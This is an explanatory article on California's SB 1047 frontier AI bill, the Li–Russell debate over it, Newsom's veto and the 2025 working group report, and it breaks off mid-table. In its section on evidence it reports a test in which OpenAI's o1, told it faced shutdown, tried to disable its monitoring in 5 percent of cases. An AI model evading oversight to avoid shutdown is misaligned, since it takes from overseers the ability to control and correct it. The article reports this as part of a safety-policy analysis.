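# Fei-Fei Li, Stuart Russell and the California frontier AI report: Berkeley and Stanford leaders on SB 1047 and after

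## The bill and the four academics

In early August 2024, two prominent Bay Area computer scientists publicly took opposite sides, a day apart, on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University argued against it in *Fortune*, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed a letter supporting it. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draft a policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Li, one of the best-known critics of SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report informed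 a successor law, SB 53.

In 2024 Li was co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which supports AI research across the university and briefs policymakers. She was known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that helped start the modern machine learning boom. That year she also co-founded World Labs, a company that builds AI models of physical space. On 28 September 2026 World Labs (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD, where Li is to be executive vice president and chief scientist. It expected the deal to close by the end of the year. The Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from October 2026, still introduces her by her Stanford titles, as Sequoia Professor of computer science and a founding director of HAI.

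Russell directed Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI systems that stay beneficial and under human control. He also co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Chayes was dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He had taught law at Stanford, but in 2024 he headed neither a Stanford nor a Berkeley center.

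A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, expensive to build, that can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Developers measure the computing power used for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights by training the finished model on additional data. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone with adequate hardware can then run the model, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about that.

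### Which models and which harms

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice) and trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the version that reached the governor.

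SB 1047 applied only to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its responsible developer, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two FLOP thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar thresholds, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment. A startup that spent $20 million training a model from scratch would therefore stay outside the bill even if the agency changed the FLOP thresholds.

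The bill separately defined a computing cluster as machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum and take longer. In June 2024 the Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models "not yet known to exist". The legislature was regulating the next generation of models, which matters when assessing either side's claims about the bill's immediate effects.

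The bill extended the original developer's duties to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost exceeding $10 million. Read literally, the fine-tuning clause leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that most users of an open-weight model would do. This may be a drafting error, since the July text had no cost figure in that clause.

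The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harms" that a covered model or its derivative caused or materially enabled. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model conducted or gave precise instructions for. The third was the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The fourth was any other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity.

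Three exclusions narrowed the definition. The first removed harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Because the test was what an ordinary person could find, harm would still count if a model expertly pieced together obscure but public virology papers into a usable bioweapon, an example Calvin gives in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors. The second exclusion covered a model that contributed nothing material to the dangerous ability of the software around it. The third covered harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explains that the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

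### What developers had to do

Before training began, the developer had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The enrolled text defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. When deciding whether to use a full shutdown, the developer had to weigh the risk that a sudden one would disrupt critical infrastructure.

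The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, name senior staff to ensure the company followed it, and publish it. The developer could redact the published version to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could ask to see the full text. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail that an outsider could check whether the developer had followed it.

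Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The developer then had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make sure, as far as possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

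"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and the bill gave courts four considerations for applying it:

- the quality of the safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- the rigor with which the developer investigated and managed the risks

None was conclusive. A developer with a protocol as good as its competitors' had a useful defense, but no safe harbor.

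Developers' obligations would have continued after a model's release. From 1 January 2026 they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. If a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model autonomously engaging in behavior no user had requested, demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General.

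The bill barred retaliation against employees who disclosed violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on critical risks. It also covered warnings that a model posed an unreasonable critical risk, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Operators of computing clusters had lighter duties, mainly to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

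### Enforcement, the board and CalCompute

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the largest penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. In those cases, a developer faced a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, that meant at most $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. Cluster operators, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

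The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction, none of which were subject to the harm condition. Of these, an injunction matters most before anything has gone wrong, but Calvin notes that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was high. Two other clauses made liability hard to escape. One voided contracts that passed it on to customers, and the other required courts to look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid it.

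A new Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the rules. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the FLOP thresholds, set binding standards for auditors and issued safety guidance each year from 2027, all subject to the board's approval.

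The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers access to the kind of hardware found mostly in large companies. A consortium of 14 people would have delivered only a design to the legislature by January 2026, preferably for a cluster within the University of California, and even that depended on a later budget appropriation.

### The amendments of August 2024

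Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions before enrolment on 3 September. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 on 21 May. In June the Assembly committee's amendments removed an exemption that had let some developers avoid most duties, and added outside audits. The later votes were less one-sided. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day.

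When Li and Russell wrote, the current version was the California Legislature's text of 3 July. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee advanced the bill with a substantial rewrite, which Tech Policy Press attributes to engagement with industry. Anthropic (2024), one of the companies the bill was likely to cover, had written to the committee's chair on 23 July offering support if the legislature amended it. The main differences between the July text and the enrolled bill are these:

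| Subject | Text of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuned covered models | At least 3×10^25 FLOP, no cost floor | Same FLOP figure, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Full shutdown | Includes "a covered model", with no mention of who controls it | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
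| Compute-based penalty | Any violation from 2026 | Only with harm or an imminent risk or threat |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing agency with a nine-member board |
| Safety protocol | Full copy to the new division | Redacted copy to the public |
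| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes loosened the bill, but some tightened it. Audits would start two years earlier, a change missing from Calvin's otherwise detailed overview, and the public would get access to documents that only a regulator would have received under the earlier text. The July version banned commercial and public use of a dangerous model, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) said the effect on companies running models in-house was unclear. The enrolled text extended the ban to in-house use.

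In June, the Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the bill required shutdown capabilities only for models that a developer itself controls, but the bill's text did not clearly say this. The shutdown definition, both then and on 3 July, applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives and not to the covered model itself. The clause could reasonably be read either way until the August amendments settled its meaning.

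## Li's case against the bill and Russell's case for it

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued on 6 August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt the public sector, universities and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She worried most about these groups, though they would never have trained a covered model themselves. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for its misuse, along with the person who misused it. Because no developer can predict every use of a model, she argued, developers would pull back and act defensively.

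She also read the bill as requiring a "kill switch" in every model above a certain size. Programmers would hesitate to build on models that others have released if those models might be deleted. Universities would suffer especially, because computer science students learn by studying open-weight models. Li called the threshold for coverage arbitrary. She was most alarmed that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

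Li's argument is strongest as a point about the supply of models. Universities and small companies cannot afford to train frontier models, so they depend on large companies that release their weights for free. A law that makes those releases legally risky can hurt students even if it places no duties on them. Li only hints at this when she asks how universities will train the next generation without access to the right models and data, but it holds up better than her more literal claims about the bill.

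Li wrote that she was not against AI governance, and she offered to work with Wiener on a different bill. She asked for rules that would support open-source development and for a "moonshot mentality" toward AI education and research. She did not propose any way to prevent the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, raised this in an open letter to her and said that without another serious proposal, he favored the bill.

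Russell made his case for the bill in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature on 7 August. He signed it with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The bill created no licensing regime, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made a developer pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been.

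The four professors feared that people would use AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that autonomous agents would add to the danger. They admitted that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but judged them probable and significant enough to justify safety testing. They based this judgment on their expertise and gave no estimates. Large developers had already promised to take many of the bill's measures, but the professors did not trust voluntary promises from companies with such strong incentives to break them. They cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry police itself. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, because employees had described "reckless" development at some AI companies. They thought regulation fell to the states because Congress was gridlocked and the Supreme Court had recently weakened federal agencies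 by ending the rule that courts should defer to their reading of unclear laws.

One of their arguments is weak. They wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But compliance costs money even if no catastrophe happens, and under the July text a developer could face a penalty based on its computing costs for a violation that harmed nobody.

TIME, which first reported the letter, printed separate comments from Bengio and Lessig but none from Russell, so the case described here is one he endorsed rather than stated in his own words. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists him among the signatories of an earlier letter with much stronger demands, which in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

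The op-ed and the letter cover largely different issues. Li does not discuss weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous agents, and the professors do not mention open-weight models, shutdowns or universities. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the bill would have required, and some of it can be settled by reading the bill.

### Who would have answered for misuse

Li overstated the liability. Misuse alone would not have made a developer liable. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer violated one of its duties, and the safety duties concerned only critical harms. The July text did set a demanding standard, "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, though the committee's June draft had said this did not mean full or even practical certainty. According to Foley & Lardner, the July text also required reasonable safeguards to stop third parties from using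 the model, or making a derivative of it, to cause critical harm. The enrolled bill required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. SB 1047 gave ordinary users no duties, so a person who misused a model would have been liable under other laws.

Marcus made a similar reply, writing that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of disasters, not to foresee every use. The "budding coders" in Li's op-ed would not spend $100 million training a model.

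A narrower version of Li's worry still holds, because developers had to anticipate what others might do to their models, and the committee itself doubted that this was possible. Under the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power that would bring a new model under the bill. Yet far less fine-tuning can change a model. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens. The committee's solution was to let regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

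Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the standard itself in a comment included in the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. He argued that companies unsure what a court would call reasonable would copy one another. Better safety methods might then look legally risky because they were unusual. His concern had some basis in the bill, which made comparison with other developers' protocols relevant in court. But courts would also have had to consider the quality of a developer's own work, so a company with a good reason for doing something new would have had a defense.

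The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explanation and defense of the bill's August text, points out that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. This fairly answers the claim that the bill invented liability for misuse. But negligence suits usually follow an injury, while SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began and let the state seek an injunction before anyone was hurt.

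### What the "kill switch" could reach

Li's reading of the shutdown clause had some basis in the July text, which clearly exempted models outside the developer's control only if they were derivatives. But that text also counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the better reading is that the developer did not have to be able to shut down a copy that a stranger had downloaded. Li's reading would have required the developer to be able to shut down the stranger's copy if it was unmodified but not if the stranger had slightly altered it, which makes little sense.

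The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed the doubt by making control a condition for the model as well as for its derivatives. Bengio (2024) replied to Li on 15 August, in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, that this condition was there so that open-source developers could comply. Marcus said the same, more cautiously, about the version he had read.

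The amended bill did not require developers to halt derivative models after a download, but the objection persisted. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a critic who said that developers would have to be able to halt all derivative models, and asked how anyone could do that once a model had been downloaded.

Some shutdown powers remained. The July text allowed a court to order a developer to shut down or delete a covered model, so Li's fear of deletion had some basis, although such an order would not have erased copies held by others. A business that used a model through the developer's online service would have lost access in a shutdown. The bill also required operators of computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if that customer was only running a model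 someone else had released. This would have affected very large customers, not a class of students. The bill never defined "controlled", so some cases are unclear, such as a model that another company hosts under contract with its developer.

### Universities and the threshold

The bill would not have covered any university model in 2024. Foley & Lardner put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, half the bill's threshold. Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but she worried that they would cross it if universities received the investment she wanted for them.

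Even then, Berkeley would probably have stayed outside the bill. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the bill's definition of "person" lists individuals, companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". This wording implies that public universities do not count. The June draft had the same definition, so this was not a late concession. Stanford, as a private university, would have counted as a person, but the bill would have covered it only if it built a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power, or did a very large fine-tune of such a model. A university that could spend that much could also afford a safety protocol, and its model would be as dangerous as the same model built by a company.

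Li described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, but a model trained from scratch had to exceed both. She was right that the numbers were only a rough guide to danger. The committee admitted that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power might one day be able to cause a critical harm, while models at the threshold might prove harmless.

She was also right that the bill did not address bias and deepfakes. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that a group of academics who supported the bill, including Lessig, conceded in September that it did not cover every risk but called it a "solid step forward". A law on weapons and cyberattacks would not have stopped the legislature from passing another on deepfakes, so this objection is more about priorities than about any harm the bill would do.

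### Four cases

The examples below show how these clauses work in practice. In each, the original model is large enough to be covered.

| Case | Text of 3 July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| A student spends $50,000 fine-tuning a downloaded copy | Derivative; the student has no duties | Read literally, neither a covered model nor a derivative; the student has no duties |
| A startup spends $12 million on fine-tuning, below 3×10^25 FLOP | Derivative; the original developer stays responsible | Same |
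| A startup spends $12 million on fine-tuning, above 3×10^25 FLOP | New covered model; the startup is its developer | Same |
| A laboratory publishes the weights | Shutdown duty for outside copies unclear, but probably none | No shutdown duty for copies it does not control |

The student is safe by a wide margin. Foley & Lardner estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2024. At that price $50,000 buys 5×10^22 FLOP, one six-hundredth of the fine-tuning threshold. The original developer's position is unclear. The enrolled text set a $10 million floor for fine-tuned derivatives, so the student's version seems to fall outside the bill. It might be covered if the student built it into an app, because a copy "combined with other software" was also a derivative. The exclusion may not have helped the original developer much anyway, since a court could still find that the model it released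 had materially enabled the harm.

The startup's $12 million would buy about 1.2×10^25 FLOP at the same price, well below the threshold. The startup would therefore have none of a developer's duties, and the original developer would have to take reasonable care over a product that another company had spent millions changing. Li's complaint about liability is most convincing in this case.

If the price of computing fell by 60 percent, the same $12 million would buy 3×10^25 FLOP. The startup would then need its own safety protocol, shutdown capability and outside audits. The four professors told the legislature that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. That was true of the original model, but the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning it. The amendments set a minimum of $10 million, which protects most small companies but not every startup.

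The laboratory had the hardest decision, which it had to make before release. It could not publish the weights if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to explain how testing dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A laboratory therefore could not rely on training its model to refuse dangerous requests if users could easily undo that training. The same model might be lawful to offer through an online service, where the developer can keep the safeguards in place and block users, but unlawful to release openly.

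Li's concern about academic access to open models holds even under the bill's definition of shutdown. The bill did not ban open release, and it excluded harms that the release had not caused or materially enabled. But it required developers to judge a risk they could no longer control once the weights were out. It also did not specify whether a court should weigh the benefits of open research when deciding if that risk was unreasonable. A cautious company might have kept its best models closed, and universities would then have lost access to them even though the bill gave universities no duties.

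Bengio accepted that the bill would have some effect of this kind. He wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be a "trivial box-checking exercise". He gave the example of an open model that people were using, in breach of its terms of service, to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. Nobody could now withdraw the model. He saw the difficulty of undoing a release as a reason to test first. Li does not answer that point in her op-ed, and Bengio did not estimate how much useful research the extra caution would prevent.

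### Allies, interests and campuses

Prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). According to CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, she objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring discrimination and deepfakes, and warned about its effect on open-source models. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, said in a statement on 16 August that she wanted "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big tech (Publicnow). In a letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still saw substantial problems with its basic design.

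Each side had interests its opponents could point to. Li's startup, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that ran a website urging people to write to the legislature against the bill. *Fortune*'s note about Li did not mention the company. Russell directed a center for research on AI safety, a field that gains influence when governments take catastrophic risks seriously. Wiener's office helped arrange Bengio's reply to Li, as *Fortune* disclosed. These interests do not change what the shutdown clause means, but they are more relevant where the two sides asked readers to trust their judgment, as Li did about the effect on open-source developers and the four professors did about the likelihood of catastrophe.

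Professors at both Berkeley and Stanford opposed the bill. The first three people to sign the veto letter were Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open-source development that AI research, including safety research, depends on. Surya Ganguli of Stanford also signed, and asked Newsom to regulate uses of AI rather than the release of models. Researchers from Berkeley and several other University of California campuses signed a separate statement opposing the bill.

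Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, was more ambivalent. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* he said that people had significantly overstated the risk of rogue AI and that he was not sure the bill's benefits were worth its costs. He thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open-source developers but still left them with a significant burden. He also said the bill required companies to evaluate "all AI projects", and gave the example of an AI that writes poetry, but the bill would have covered a poetry model only if it met the same size and cost thresholds as any other model.

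Neither Chayes nor Cuéllar appears to have taken a public position on SB 1047 in 2024, and neither is among the veto letter's 228 listed signatories.

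## The veto and the working group's report

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI and its capabilities were heading.

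Newsom had a point about smaller models. Unless the legislature lowered the bill's $100 million threshold, a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law. The veto, however, left both that model and the large ones unregulated. His complaint about basic functions was weaker. SB 1047's safety duties concerned weapons, cyberattacks and comparable disasters, and a model that can help someone build a bioweapon is dangerous whether or not a hospital or bank is using it.

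Although he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

The same day, Newsom announced that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes would help the state develop guardrails (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li said that governing AI well would depend on scientific evidence. Chayes wanted to support innovation and academic research while protecting people from "bad actors and grave harms". Cuéllar spoke of enormous benefits and real risks. None of them mentioned SB 1047. No prominent supporter of the bill received a role comparable to Li's.

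### How the group worked

In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would take public comments on a draft and finish by summer 2025. It published the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, under the three co-leads. The authors neither support nor oppose any bill, and speak for themselves rather than their institutions.

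The contributors came from both sides of the 2024 dispute. Joseph Gonzalez, one of the first to sign the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, was a senior adviser, and his fellow signer Ion Stoica reviewed the draft. So did Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting the bill. Reviewing the draft does not mean endorsing it, and the report does not include each reviewer's opinion. Russell is not listed as a reviewer, but he contributed indirectly as one of the many co-authors of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by Bengio. The group took most of its account of AI's abilities and dangers from that survey.

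### What counts as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that Newsom's request for an empirical basis was a reason to wait until AI had caused a disaster, as opponents of regulation could have read it. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They accept as evidence not only harm that has already happened but also historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

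One of the report's examples comes from a test of OpenAI's model o1. Testers led the model to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. In 5 percent of cases, it tried to disable the monitoring. According to the report, results like this probably do not show an immediate danger, but they do show how hard it may become to measure what models can do and to control them.

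The working group's report groups risks by the strength of the evidence for them, as the International AI Safety Report does. Scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations have already caused clear harm. The evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control is growing but incomplete. Some experts think these dangers are decades away, while others think they could cause harm across society within months.

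Bommasani and colleagues recommend judging uncertain risks by "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. SB 1047 took a similar approach when it excluded harmful information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The test works well for a chatbot that repeats a public web page but is less helpful for loss of control, since no earlier technology provides an obvious baseline.

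The group responds to uncertainty by recommending policies that generate evidence. Lawmakers risk writing useless rules if they act too early and being too late if they wait for proof. Laws that require disclosure or incident reports are useful in either case, because the state can use the information to decide whether it needs to do more. But a disclosure law does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. If such models arrive as soon as pessimists expect, the state might not have time to collect the evidence and then pass a second law.

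### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and oil

The first of the group's three main historical cases is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s, but policymakers mostly reacted to individual incidents. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove easily. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage safety early, while designs are still easy to change.

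In the tobacco case, cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning, and weak federal regulation later overrode stronger state efforts. Much of the truth came out through lawsuits, decades after it could have helped smokers. The group concludes that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check what they disclose.

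Oil companies also knew more than they told the public. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with an estimated accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group thinks independent assessment could have given governments better evidence to act on. Under the approach it calls "trust but verify", the state should use developers' expertise, because they know their models best, and have someone else check their safety claims.

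Some commenters on the draft thought these comparisons were unfair. AI companies publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and release model weights, which tobacco and oil companies never did with their internal research. The final version says the comparisons do not mean that AI companies share those industries' motives or will follow the same path. It acknowledges the companies' published safety frameworks, but adds that "only time" will show whether real accountability follows.

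That reply is reasonable, because the argument does not depend on bad motives. A company that profits from a product and knows more about it than the public does has a reason to play down its risks, even if its staff are honest. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group that commented on the draft, pointed out that some AI companies had already begun to disclose less under competitive pressure.

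A bigger weakness in the choice of cases is that the early warnings turned out to be right in all three, so the cases cannot show how often early warnings are wrong or how much is lost by acting on a false one. The report adds three short examples of regulation that worked (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts), but those also concern real dangers. It acknowledges that AI differs from seat belts in an important way, because individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

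### What the group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish information in five areas:

- how they obtained their training data
- which risks they found and what they did about them
- how they protect model weights from theft
- how they and outsiders tested a model before release
- how people use the model afterwards

The working group generally prefers publication to confidential reports, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. Commercially sensitive details could go to the government alone. For tests by outsiders, the group wants disclosure of how much time and access the testers had and whether the developer paid them. It suggests collecting usage data from the services that host models, since the developer of an open-weight model often cannot tell who is running it.

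The group used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on 100 kinds of information, to show how little companies disclosed. On average, the developers earned 34 percent of the available points for training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation and 15 percent for downstream impact. Bommasani and some of his co-authors also produce the index, so it is not an independent check on their argument.

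The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average total score had fallen from 58 to about 41 out of 100. Companies averaged 31 percent on how they acquired data, 15 percent on the properties of that data, 37 percent on mitigations and 29 percent on impact. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the apparent gains on mitigations and impact mean little, and the drop in the total is uncertain. Only 30 percent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). This decline is more telling than the scores, and it supports the group's view that voluntary disclosure is unreliable.

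Developers can disclose only what they know, so the group also wants legal protection for independent evaluators. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts or being sued. A "safe harbor" would protect those who test models in good faith, as similar rules protect people who look for security holes in software. The group also wants a system for passing researchers' findings to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

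The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed this but said the draft had left out independent assessment before a model's release. The final version proposes that developers describe any such testing, but not that they be required to allow it. The center also wanted test results detailed enough for experts to repeat the tests, since they can learn very little from a label such as "medium risk". Because companies now update their models often and in small steps, it suggested reports at regular intervals as well as at major releases.

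On whistleblowers, the group mostly offers lawmakers options rather than firm proposals. Many existing laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. An employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have no protection, since the breach might not be illegal. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider covering such reports, and discuss including contractors. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI went further, seeking protection for anyone who discloses a risk to public safety, even if the company has violated neither the law nor its own policy.

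The last main recommendation is adverse event reporting, a system for recording harm after a product is in use. Aviation and vaccine regulators already run such systems. Reporting would be mandatory for AI developers and voluntary for users. The government would start with a short, precise list of harms, so that trivial reports did not distract from serious ones, and expand it as it learned more. It would pass reports to the agencies that already regulate the relevant field, which might be able to act without a new AI law. The report warns that companies often fail to disclose harms even when the law requires it, and that the state would need staff to investigate.

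They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its model well enough before release and publishes a summary. That would weaken the system, whose main purpose is to catch harms that testing misses.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold determines which developers a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four types, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model's properties (such as its results in risk tests) and the model's impact (such as its number of users). Lawmakers should start with the type that matches their aim, then ask when the figure becomes available, how well it can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it.

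The authors use DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very influential open-weight model called R1, to argue against thresholds based on company size. Working the same example through all four types shows that each has its own problem:

| Threshold | When the figure is available | Measurement and outside checks | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: staff or revenue | Before training | Usually simple | A small-company exemption could leave it out |
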